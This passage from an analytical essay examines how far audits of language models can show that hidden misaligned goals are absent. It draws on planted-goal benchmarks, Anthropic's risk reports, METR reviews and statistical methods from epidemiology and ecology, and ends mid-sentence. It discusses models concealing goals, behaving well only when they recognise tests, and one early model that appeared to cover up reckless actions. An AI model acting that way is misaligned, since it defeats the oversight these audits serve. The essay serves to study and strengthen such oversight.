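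Anthropic supplements those counts with two arguments. It reasons that heavy use after release would have exposed any hidden goals in earlier models, and that nobody saw signs of them. It also reports that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Both arguments lower the prior probability of misalignment, but Anthropic gives them less weight than before because Mythos Preview is so much more capable than its predecessors. For the same reason, it has limited confidence that results from Sonnet 4 will generalise.

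Researchers also gave recent Claude models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had an investigator agent try to extract it over long conversations. None of the models kept it reliably, which suggests that a model with a hidden goal would reveal something during an audit. Anthropic acknowledges that a secret may be harder to keep when it is in the prompt, so a model that acquired a goal in training might hide it better. The ten quirks in the first row of the table were also in the prompt, so their 70% detection rate may be too high for trained quirks.

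Anthropic says that a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models provides further reassurance. The most specific example in the update comes from the system card for Mythos Preview, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model. Researchers suppressed internal directions related to the model's awareness of being tested and checked whether it then behaved worse. It became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, but its tendencies towards deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

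If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, suppressing that awareness should have exposed its misbehaviour. But this is another negative result with an unknown sensitivity, because the chosen directions might capture only part of the model's awareness. Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal this kind of misbehaviour. It also did not use the method in its most realistic tests. It relies mainly on observing the model in real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. Those observations don't depend on the planted exercises, but they cover only the situations that staff happened to create.

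### The August report and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the reasoning as a series of numbered claims. One of them is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, which is in effect a claim of absence. Four supporting claims each make a weaker statement:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
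- The training of the models in question is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

None of these lines of evidence would justify "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. They may share a weakness. The clean record of earlier models is evidence only to the extent that audits and everyday use would have revealed a hidden goal in one of them. If such goals are hard to detect, both that record and the new assessment are weaker evidence than they appear.

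For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic claims that the expected harm is low, not that the misalignment is very unlikely to exist. The claim about harm is easier to defend after the missed model. The report's stated limitations include that models may be better at covert action and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Each would make the true detection rate lower than the one measured on planted models. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", as reported in ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

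METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. A reader can find an argument weak and still accept its conclusion on other grounds, such as a low prior.

However, the review can't settle how sensitive the audits are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working only from a report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't rerun an audit or plant a goal of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact the text, but it made no redactions, and METR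 did not change its conclusions during the process.

METR had somewhat more information when it examined Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted version of that report and other materials. It found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in some places. METR expects the terms of future reviews to change following Anthropic's announcement about access for independent evaluators. The most useful addition would be a set of models with planted goals that an outside group has built and Anthropic's auditors have never seen, because Anthropic would then no longer choose both the test cases and the auditors.

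### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

All of this evidence depends on planted goals being about as hard to find as goals that arise by accident in training. There are reasons to think they could be either easier or harder to find.

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that develop gradually over a long training process. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models are narrow fine-tunes, each taught one behaviour through brief extra training. Earlier research suggests that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A goal that developed gradually could be spread more thinly across those representations, with no recent change for an auditor to notice.

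But researchers often work hard to hide what they plant, and accidental flaws may not be hidden this way. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and Anthropic says it extensively optimised the Haiku model from the 2025 game to make its trait hard to discover. Misalignment left over from a model's early training on human text may never have become active later, so the model would not have learned to disguise it. Anthropic expects some flaws of this kind to be quite open once the right input triggers them.

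A coherent goal would influence many of a model's actions during training. Because training penalises the misbehaviour it detects, a goal that survived would more likely be one that led the model to avoid detection, which would also make it harder for a later audit to find. Goals that researchers add to a finished model have not gone through this selection. If a model conceals what it represents, detection rates measured on models that do not conceal it will overstate the audit's sensitivity.

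AuditBench provides direct evidence that detection rates depend on how a behaviour is planted. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger. It probably did so well because it has the model continue a document, and these models had learned the behaviour from documents. On models trained on conversations with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of 12 did worse. The 14 behaviours and the underlying model were the same throughout. Since changing how a behaviour is planted can remove nearly all of a tool's advantage, that advantage may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

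The exercise with the four Sonnet 4 variants is the closest existing match to a natural case, because their misalignment came from realistic versions of Anthropic's training. But all four came from closely related processes and one underlying model, so they may share whatever made them detectable. Anthropic's list of possible sources of misalignment also includes a model that deliberately acts harmless during training to protect a goal it already has. None of the exercises in the update reproduces a goal that arose and survived in that way.

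Auditors could supplement planted cases with flaws that nobody planted. For example, early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases appeared to cover them up. A developer could record whether auditors found each such problem before users did. The share that auditors found first would be a detection rate for natural flaws, so there would be no need to assume that planted flaws are similar. This rate would still leave out flaws that neither auditors nor users noticed.

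## Estimating misses without a full list of instances

Detection rates from planted goals apply to natural goals only if the two are about equally hard to find. Auditors can also estimate the number of misses from the results of the search. Ecologists estimate how many fish they failed to catch, vets certify herds as free of a disease after testing a sample, and lawyers estimate how many relevant documents a search missed, all without a full list of what was there.

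These methods come from outside interpretability, and the studies that developed them did not test them on network features. Researchers have measured some of the quantities the methods use on such features, such as how reliably single latents fire and how far two dictionaries overlap. An auditor who uses one of these methods still has to check whether its assumptions hold for network features.

### No detections in n trials

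Suppose a concept is active on a fraction p of inputs, and an auditor examines n random inputs with a test that never misses. The probability of finding no instance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

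If an auditor finds no sign of a concept in 3,000 inputs, the 95% upper bound on how often it occurs is about 0.1% of inputs. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that allows up to 1,000 instances a day. If a concept is active on one input in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance that it appears at least once, and one million inputs give a 63% chance.

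Medical researchers use the rule of three when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the trial studied, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The rule uses only the number of patients.

The bound also applies only to the kind of input that the auditor sampled. If a password triggers a hidden behaviour, the behaviour could occur on one in a billion ordinary inputs and on every input that contains the password. Testing millions of ordinary inputs without seeing the behaviour reveals almost nothing about how often it occurs when the password is present.

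### Surveys that show freedom from disease

Vets have adapted this calculation to tests that miss some cases. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that absolute proof of freedom would require a perfect test on every animal. Vets instead choose a design prevalence, which is the level of infection that the survey must be able to detect. If p is the design prevalence and Se the test's sensitivity, each randomly chosen animal has a probability p × Se of being infected and testing positive. The survey therefore detects the infection with probability

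1 − (1 − p × Se)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × Se)

An audit with a design prevalence of 1% and a latent that fires on half of all instances needs 598 inputs, compared with 299 for a perfect test. If all 598 test negative, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the concept is active on fewer than 1% of inputs of this kind, which is a much weaker claim than absence. At a design prevalence of one in a million, the same latent would need about 6 million inputs.

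The formula assumes no false positives. Vets justify this by retesting every animal that tests positive, so an auditor would likewise have to investigate every hit.

Vets can test fewer animals if they choose ones at higher risk. Similarly, if an auditor knows that a concept, when present, is active on at least 10% of a certain kind of input, 59 of those inputs are enough. But a survey with no positives can't show which inputs are high-risk, so the auditor has to know this from another source.

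Overestimating sensitivity can make the sample much too small. An auditor who believes Se is 0.9 will stop at 332 inputs, but if the true value is 0.1, the chance of detecting the concept is 28%. The relevant sensitivity is that of the whole procedure, which can be well below that of its main component. Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026), in *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, used a neural network to find solar panels on French rooftops. Its recall was 0.84 on the benchmark, but 0.61 after all the later processing steps.

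The formula also assumes that the test's misses are independent, so it doesn't apply if the dictionary has no latent for the concept.

Inputs may not be independent either, for example when an auditor samples several positions from each text. For animals from the same herd, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* multiplies the required sample by the design effect,

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

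where b is the number of animals tested per herd and ρ measures how similar animals in the same herd are. By analogy, suppose an auditor examines 600 positions, 20 from each of 30 texts, and ρ is 0.3. Then D is 6.7, and the 600 positions are worth roughly 90 independent ones. The chance of detection falls from 95% to about 36%.

### A negative survey that was wrong

Between August 2014 and June 2016, health workers in Nigeria found no wild poliovirus, either in children with sudden paralysis or in sewage. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strong this evidence of absence was. The paper modelled each kind of surveillance as a chain of steps, like the five steps of a feature search. For paralysis surveillance, an infection must cause paralysis, someone must report it, health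 workers must collect adequate samples, and a laboratory must detect the virus.

Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and few people lived near a sewage sampling site, so paralysis surveillance and sewage sampling together had only a 5–9% chance per month of detecting the virus at the design prevalence, which was one infection per 100,000 children in at least one of 774 districts. If the monthly chance is 7%, the probability of missing the virus for 23 months in a row is 0.93²³, or 19%. With a 50% prior probability that the country was free of the virus, 23 months without a detection raise that probability to 84%, close to the full model's 85%. But the virus had been circulating throughout, and it was detected again in July 2016.

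Nightingale and colleagues consider their estimate consistent with this outcome. They also calculated a 98% probability of freedom from the virus by August 2020, when officials declared it eliminated. This supports the model only modestly, because an estimate of 85% is compatible with either outcome.

Under a different assumption, a design prevalence of one in 10,000, the same model gave a high probability of freedom from the virus by mid-2015, when it was still circulating. An earlier model had predicted that surveillance would almost certainly detect the virus before the end of 2015 if it was still present. An auditor who is wrong about the lowest rate at which a hidden goal would be visible, or about the sensitivity of the tools, could be just as overconfident.

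### Sampling what the search rejected

Lawyers who use software to select documents for review face a problem much like an auditor's, because they need to estimate how many relevant documents the software rejected. They call the share of rejected documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field became oddly fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin amounts to 2,000 documents if the software rejected 100,000, so it is of little use when relevant documents are rare.

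Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that an auditor has to check inputs that a latent didn't flag. Even if the auditor has labelled every flagged input, those labels would be the same whether none or all of the unflagged inputs contained the concept. Without further assumptions, the labels therefore can't rule out that every unflagged input is a miss. The same problem causes verification bias, and sampling unflagged inputs is the direct remedy.

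Suppose the auditor confirms 500 true instances among the flagged inputs, and the latent rejected another 100,000 inputs. People read 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and find no instances. By the rule of three, the rate among rejected inputs is at most 0.3%, so the latent missed at most about 300. Its recall is therefore at least

500 / (500 + 300)

or about 62%. If the readers had found two instances, the upper bound on misses would be about 630, and the lower bound on recall would fall to 44%.

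Stronger claims require reading many more inputs. To show that recall is at least 95%, the auditor has to rule out more than 26 misses, which takes about 10,500 clean labels, a tenth of the rejected inputs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that to reliably rule out m misses among N rejected inputs when there are none, the auditor in any valid audit must read a number of inputs proportional to N/m on average, even when choosing each input based on the previous labels.

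For rare concepts, the best estimate of misses can vary widely, which is one reason to report a bound instead. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, used a list of restaurants with 106 duplicates among 367,653 pairs of records. They drew four random samples of 2% and scaled up the number of duplicates in each to estimate the total. Each duplicate in a sample adds 50 to the estimate, so the results depended heavily on the sample.

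A bound on misses can also seem stronger than it is when the concept is rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of an audit that certifies that misses make up at most 0.5% of all inputs. If the concept occurs in 1% of inputs, the search could still be missing half of the concept's instances.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that an auditor could easily break. First, the auditor must settle on the search before seeing the labels. If the readers find a miss and the auditor adds a latent to catch it, the new search must be tested on a fresh sample. Second, the labels must be correct. If readers recognise only half of the instances they see, the bound on misses in the example doubles to about 600, and the recall bound falls to 45%. Labels for strategic deception are especially doubtful, for the reasons Smith and colleagues give.

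If the search flags nothing, every input counts as rejected. Recall is zero if the concept occurs in any of them and undefined if it occurs in none. The method then reduces to the rule of three with human readers as the test, so any evidence of absence comes from their reading and not from the dictionary.

### Capture and recapture

If two people search for the same things independently, the overlap between their results shows how thorough each search was. Suppose one search finds 40 instances of a concept, another finds 30, and 24 are in both. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40 instances, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all instances, there are 50 in total, because 30 is 60% of 50. The two searches found 46 different instances between them, so about 4 were missed by both.

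In general, if the searches find a and b instances with m in common, the estimated total is ab/m, and the estimated number that both missed is

(a − m)(b − m) / m

Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord. They point out that the simple formula does not show how accurate its estimate is. It also estimates zero misses whenever one search finds everything the other found, even though both could have missed something.

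Their Bayesian version assumes that both searches look for everything and have unknown success rates. The expected number of misses is then

(a − m + 1)(b − m + 1) / m

with a variance of

(a − m + 1)(b − m + 1)(a + 1)(b + 1) / [m²(m − 1)]

In the audit example, this gives about 5 misses with a standard deviation of 3.4, so 10 misses would not be surprising. The estimate is much worse when the overlap is small. Webster and Kemp recalculate a case in which lists of 21 and 19 people shared one person. The estimated total is 438, and its standard deviation is undefined.

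The method works best when the overlap is large. In a medical literature review, two researchers found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common. Webster and Kemp estimate that the two researchers together missed about 4, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

To calculate the overlap, the auditor must know when two searches have found the same instance. This is easy if each instance is a whole input, but harder if one tool counts deceptive statements in a long text and another describes the text in words. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the counts alone can be enough. If two inspectors examine the same items, items with more defects tend to give both inspectors higher counts. The average number of defects per item is then the product of the inspectors' average counts divided by the covariance of those counts.

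For example, suppose two tools report averages of 4 and 7 deceptive statements per text, and the covariance of their counts is 2.8. The estimate is 4 × 7 / 2.8 = 10 statements per text, so the tools detect 40% and 70% of them. This assumes that the true counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If deceptive statements are more concentrated in certain texts, so that the variance is 25% higher than the mean, the estimate falls from 10 to 8 and both tools appear more sensitive than they are.

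Capture-recapture can't support a claim that a concept is completely absent, because the formula divides zero by zero when both searches find nothing. The method is better suited to an auditor who has already found some instances, such as prompts that trigger a backdoor, and wants to estimate how many more there might be.

### Several searches and the instances found only once

With more than two searches, an auditor can use the number of instances that only one search found. Many such instances suggest that there are others that no search found. If t searches produce f₁ instances found exactly once and f₂ found exactly twice, Chao's estimator puts the number that all of them missed at no less than

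[(t − 1)/t] × f₁² / (2f₂)

on average. Suppose ten searches find 80 instances, of which 20 appear in one search only and 10 in exactly two. The formula gives 0.9 × 400/20 = 18, so the expected total is at least 98.

The estimator allows some instances to be harder to find than others, unlike the simple two-search formula. But it gives a minimum number of misses, and an auditor who wants to show that little is missing needs a maximum. Suppose there are 100 instances, and each of ten independent searches has a 50% chance of finding each of the first fifty and a 2% chance of finding each of the rest. On average, the searches find 59 instances and miss 41, but the estimator gives a minimum of 12 misses.

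Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) use Chao's estimator to decide when people screening documents can stop reading (*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*). The estimator performed well on several datasets in their simulations. Document review suits the method because a person confirms each find.

Unchecked false alarms can badly inflate the estimate. Chung and colleagues studied this problem in workers looking for errors in a database. A false alarm typically comes from only one worker, so it looks like a rare find and raises the estimated number of undiscovered errors. If ten false alarms, each from a single search, were included in the audit example above, f₁ would rise from 20 to 30 and the estimated number of misses from 18 to about 40. Chung and colleagues propose tracking changes in the workers' majority opinion instead, which is less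 sensitive to individual mistakes.

Software testers face a question closer to an auditor's when a test finds no bugs. A fuzzer is a program that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for failures. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught. Ecologists can estimate the probability that the next animal will belong to a new species. The standard Good–Turing estimate is

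f₁ / n

where n is the number of animals caught and f₁ is now the number of species seen exactly once.

Suppose an auditor runs a model on a million inputs and classifies each input by its strongest latent. If 50 latents were each strongest on exactly one input, the Good–Turing estimate gives a chance of about 50 in a million, or one in 20,000, that the next input's strongest latent was not strongest on any earlier input. The rule of three gives a smaller figure, 3 in a million, for a single concept that the auditor looked for and never found. The Good–Turing estimate covers everything new at once, including features that nobody has named, so it is relevant to the hope of listing every feature.

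Böhme tested the approach by running a widely used fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results. This is encouraging for audits in which an AI agent also adapts its questions as it goes. But the estimate applies only to the next input from the same source, so a one-in-20,000 chance offers little protection against someone deliberately looking for an input that triggers a harmful behaviour. And if the dictionary has no latent for a feature, that feature can't be counted as new however often it occurs.

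### Two imperfect tests and no reference standard

The estimates from overlaps assume that somebody has checked every find, which may be impossible for a concept such as strategic deception. Latent-class analysis tries to estimate the error rates of several tests without knowing the right answers. "Latent" here means that nobody observes which inputs belong to the class. The term is unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

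The best-known version, by Hui and Walter, needs two tests and two populations in which the concept is present at different rates. Each input has one of four pairs of results. The frequencies of the four pairs add up to 1, so each population gives three independent frequencies, six in total. There are also six unknowns, which are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population.

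If the tests err independently, the frequency of a double positive in a population with prevalence π is

π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

and the other frequencies have similar formulas. An auditor might apply a latent and a probe to 10,000 transcripts of bluffing games and 10,000 of ordinary negotiations, and get these results:

| Latent | Probe | Bluffing games | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
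| Positive | Positive | 1,950 | 525 |
| Positive | Negative | 750 | 525 |
| Negative | Positive | 1,850 | 1,175 |
| Negative | Negative | 5,450 | 7,775 |

If both tests do better than chance, only one set of values fits. The concept is present in 40% of the games and 10% of the negotiations. The latent has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, while the probe has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Both tests therefore missed 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of instances, or 320 of the 4,000 in the games and 80 of the 1,000 in the negotiations.

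The calculation assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, which is doubtful if lies are blatant in the games and subtle in the negotiations. It also has exactly as many unknowns as frequencies, so it can fit the results perfectly even when its assumptions are false. A good fit is therefore no evidence for them.

The analysis may find a different class from the one the auditor had in mind. Meletis and colleagues describe this problem in cattle. Some infected animals shed large amounts of virus without producing antibodies, while others shed it briefly and then have antibodies for years. If vets are unsure of their tests' error rates, the model's estimates may reflect a different definition of an infected herd from theirs. Similarly, if a latent and a probe both respond to talk of secrets, the analysis could estimate how often transcripts mention secrets, and the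 auditor could mistake the result for the prevalence of deception.

### Searches that share blind spots

Estimates based on the overlap between searches are too low when the searches tend to miss the same instances. Suppose a concept has 200 instances, 100 easy and 100 hard, and each of two searches has an 80% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each search finds 90 instances, and the two share 65 (64 easy and 1 hard). The estimated total is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. The searches found 115 between them, so they appear to have missed about 10 when they actually missed 85.

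This happens even though neither search influences the other. The finds overlap heavily because both searches mostly find the easy instances, and the formula interprets a large overlap as thoroughness. More generally, if the searches detect average fractions A and B of N instances, and c is the covariance of their detection probabilities across instances, the estimated total is approximately

N × AB / (AB + c)

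If both searches tend to find the same instances, c is positive and the estimate is too low. If they tend to find different instances, for example because one works mainly in English and the other in French, c is negative and the estimate is too high.

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations are likely to have a positive c, because they tend to miss the same rare concepts. They can share these gaps even if they divide common concepts differently, so a positive c is consistent with the title of a paper that Peng and colleagues cite, "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (Paulo and Belrose, 2025).

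The overlap between two dictionaries also gives no reliable estimate of the number of features in a model. In Peng and colleagues' comparison of dictionaries with 16,384 latents, 26–59% of directions had a close match. Dividing 16,384 by these fractions gives between about 28,000 and 63,000 features. Some unmatched latents may be training artefacts that correspond to no real feature, which would make this estimate too high. Features that both dictionaries tend to miss would make it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

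Even very different methods can fail for the same reason. Polio surveillance tests both children and sewage, and conflict made parts of north-eastern Nigeria hard to reach for both kinds of testing. Nightingale and colleagues treated the two systems as independent but found a weak positive correlation (0.28) between the estimated sensitivities of the two across districts and months. They acknowledge that such dependence would make their estimate of overall sensitivity too high, though they don't think it would change their conclusions.

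An auditor can reduce the dependence between searches by combining ones that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a dictionary and a probe trained on labelled examples. If some dependence remains, Webster and Kemp suggest treating the result as a lower bound on the number of misses, which they consider better than no estimate. A high lower bound shows that the search was poor, but a low one is only weak evidence that few instances were missed.

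None of these methods can count instances that every search is certain to miss. In the earlier example, two searches found 40 and 30 instances with 24 in common, which suggested a total of 50. If the model also had 5,000 instances in a form that neither search could detect, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50. Any formula that uses only those counts must give the same answer in both cases.

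More searches of the same kind don't help, because the undetectable instances add nothing to f₁ or f₂. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limit and estimate only the errors that an infinite number of workers would find. Latent-class analysis has the same limit. If 1,000 of the 6,000 game transcripts that appeared free of deception contained a kind of deception that both tests flagged no more often than honest text, the table would look the same. The latent's true sensitivity in the games would be 49% instead of 60%, and the number of instances missed by both tests would be 1,175 instead of 320.

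Having people read a sample of the inputs that automated searches rejected can reveal instances that every search missed, because the readers decide what counts without relying on the model's features. But it can't reveal instances that the readers don't recognise or that don't occur in the inputs the auditor collected.

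## Controls and pre-registration

Most of the estimates above assume that the auditor settled on the search before seeing any results. An auditor who makes decisions after seeing results can report a concept as absent even when the search found something. To guard against this, researchers in other sciences pre-register their studies by recording a dated plan before they see the data. They also run controls, which are cases with a known answer, through the same procedure.

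### How an auditor's choices can produce a negative result

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) warns of researchers who keep trying tools and thresholds until a result looks favourable. Scientists usually worry that such choices create false discoveries. For a company that wants to release a model, however, the favourable result is usually that the audit found nothing, so the same habit leads audits to miss concepts that are present.

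An auditor who stops early is more likely to miss a concept. In the earlier survey example, 598 inputs gave a 95% chance of detecting a concept active on 1% of inputs, using a latent that fires on half of the concept's instances. An auditor who stopped after 200 inputs because nothing had turned up would have had only a 63% chance of detecting it.

An auditor can also explain away a hit. Suppose a search for deception turns up a latent that fires on bluffing in poker. The auditor may decide that games don't count as deception, raise the threshold so that the latent no longer passes, or dismiss it as noise because it also fires on a few recipes. Any of these decisions could be right, but the auditor might not have looked for reasons to make them if the hit had not been inconvenient.

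The losses from such decisions compound. If a search detects a concept 80% of the time and each of the three decisions discards a fifth of the remaining hits, sensitivity falls to 0.8 × 0.8³, or 41%. With a prior of 10% and an initial specificity of 95%, the chance that the concept is present after a negative result rises from 2.3% to 6.3%. An auditor who measured sensitivity before making these decisions will still report it as 80%.

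### A plan for one concept

Suppose a developer says it has trained a chatbot to stop inferring whether users are under 18. An auditor wants to know whether the model has still learned to represent this when users don't mention their age. A registered plan could look like this:

| What the plan fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept | The user is under 18. Conversations that state an age, birth date or school year are excluded. |
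| Inputs | 6,000 conversations with volunteers of known age, half of them under 18, on matched topics. The auditor builds the tests on 4,000 and keeps 2,000 for one final test. |
| Layers and dictionaries | Layers 12, 24 and 36, with one named dictionary for each, trained on chat text |
| Search effort | Rank every latent in all three dictionaries. At each layer, train one classifier on the best 20 latents and one linear probe on the full activation. Only the most accurate of these six goes to the final test. |
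| Threshold | The classifier reports "under 18" when its probability exceeds 50%. |
| Smallest presence worth detecting | Accuracy five percentage points higher than the same procedure achieves on a copy of the model with random weights |
| Sensitivity required | The procedure detects at least 36 of 40 other user traits that the model can guess when asked, and detects age in the model before retraining. |
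| Present | The 95% interval for the gain in accuracy is entirely above five points. |
| Absent | The interval is entirely below five points, and the audit meets the sensitivity requirement. |
| Undecided | Any other result |

"Absent" in this plan means that any gain is smaller than five points, because no finite test can show that the gain is exactly zero. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. It differs from an ordinary significance test, which checks only whether the data rule out a gain of zero.

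Whether the audit is conclusive depends on the number of conversations. Suppose that exactly one of the model and its random copy answers correctly on 40% of conversations. With 2,000 conversations, the standard error of the gain is about √(0.4/2000), or 1.4 points, so the 95% interval extends 2.8 points either side of the estimate. The interval falls entirely below five points 94% of the time if the true gain is zero, and 2.5% of the time if it is exactly five points.

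With 500 conversations, the interval extends 5.5 points on either side of the observed gain, so a gain of four points would give an interval from −1.5 to 9.5. That gain would not be statistically significant, and a careless auditor might report the concept absent, although the data are compatible with a gain almost twice the plan's limit. Under the plan, the result is undecided. Even if the true gain were zero, the verdict with 500 conversations would be "absent" only 42% of the time.

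An auditor can show this limit by reporting the minimum detectable effect, commonly the gain that the test would have an 80% chance of distinguishing from zero. Here it is about 4 points with 2,000 conversations and 8 points with 500. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, report such a figure with every null result in a study of how sound affects listeners. None of their methods could predict listeners' physical responses well. They describe this as failing to recover the information, not as showing that it is absent.

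### Positive controls

The 40 other traits in the plan are positive controls. If the audit detects at least 36 of them, its true detection rate for traits of this kind is above 78% with 95% confidence. An audit with a true rate of 95% would detect at least 36 about 95% of the time, so the plan rarely rejects a good procedure. If the audit detects fewer than 36, a failure to find age counts as inconclusive rather than negative, because the procedure misses too many traits that the model does represent.

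The controls should be about as hard to detect as the audited concept. Detecting age in conversations where users state it would show that the code runs, but it would give little evidence that the audit can detect subtler cases. The model before retraining is the closest match to the audited one, but it's a single case, so the plan uses both kinds of control.

Eftekharizadeh's study shows what can go wrong with an easy control. It tests whether language models draw on the cause of an answer when they explain it. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

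One test looked for the few components that carried the cue's influence. In an earlier experiment with a different cue, it worked well on the answers, where 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect. The effect on the explanations was much smaller, and the measurements failed both parts of a check on whether the test had enough power. The check was needed because the earlier success on a large effect did not show that the test could detect a small one. Without the check, a weak result could have meant either that the influence was spread over many components or that the test couldn't detect it.

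### Random networks as null controls

Null controls are cases in which the audit should find nothing. They mainly guard against false positives, but they also matter when an audit reports a concept as absent, because an auditor who dismisses a latent as noise needs a measure of noise that doesn't depend on how inconvenient the latent is for that conclusion.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis of a kind common at the time found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, to show how such analyses can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks, which is to run the whole analysis on copies of the network with random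 weights. If B is the number of copies and k is how many of them score at least as high as the real network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

is the p-value for the hypothesis that the real network's score is no better than chance variation among random ones. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

Comparing trained models with copies that have random weights changes the interpretation of some familiar results. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 copies with random weights. In another test, probes predicted the location of places from their names. The input embeddings of Pythia-160M alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly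 better than the random ones.

A model's activations may contain information about a concept even if a probe does no better on them than on those of a randomly initialized copy. Suppose teenagers' vocabulary lets a probe on the random network identify users under 18 with 60% accuracy, and a probe on the trained model does no better. The model has apparently not learned to infer age, but anyone who can read its activations can tell whether a user is under 18 with 60% accuracy. An auditor concerned about privacy should therefore compare the probe's accuracy with guessing, while one who wants to know what the model has learned should compare it with the accuracy on the random network.

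### Searching a million latents

An auditor working with a large dictionary can easily make the error that the salmon study exposed. Suppose the auditor scores each of a million latents by how differently it fires on texts with and without the concept, divided by the standard error of that difference. Scores for latents unrelated to the concept follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for the latent that represents the concept have a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation.

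| Threshold | Unrelated latents that pass | Chance that the concept's latent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 16% |
| 4 | 32 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 84% |
| 2 | 22,750 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 makes the auditor much more likely to flag the right latent, but it also multiplies the number of false alarms by more than 40. An auditor who has time to read only 50 of 1,350 flagged latents may well never reach the right one.

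The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% chance across a million latents, the threshold rises to 5.33, and the concept's latent passes only 9% of the time. Positive results under such a strict correction are trustworthy, but a negative result is almost no evidence that the concept is absent. More data can fix this because a real latent's score grows with the square root of the number of texts. The latent passes the corrected threshold 63% of the time with twice as many texts, and more than 99% of the time with four times as many.

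A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported latents that are false alarms. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that keeps its correlations with the other latents but has no link of its own to the concept. A classifier receives both the latents and their knockoffs, and each latent gets a score W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many of those at or above t are false alarms. The method chooses the smallest t for which

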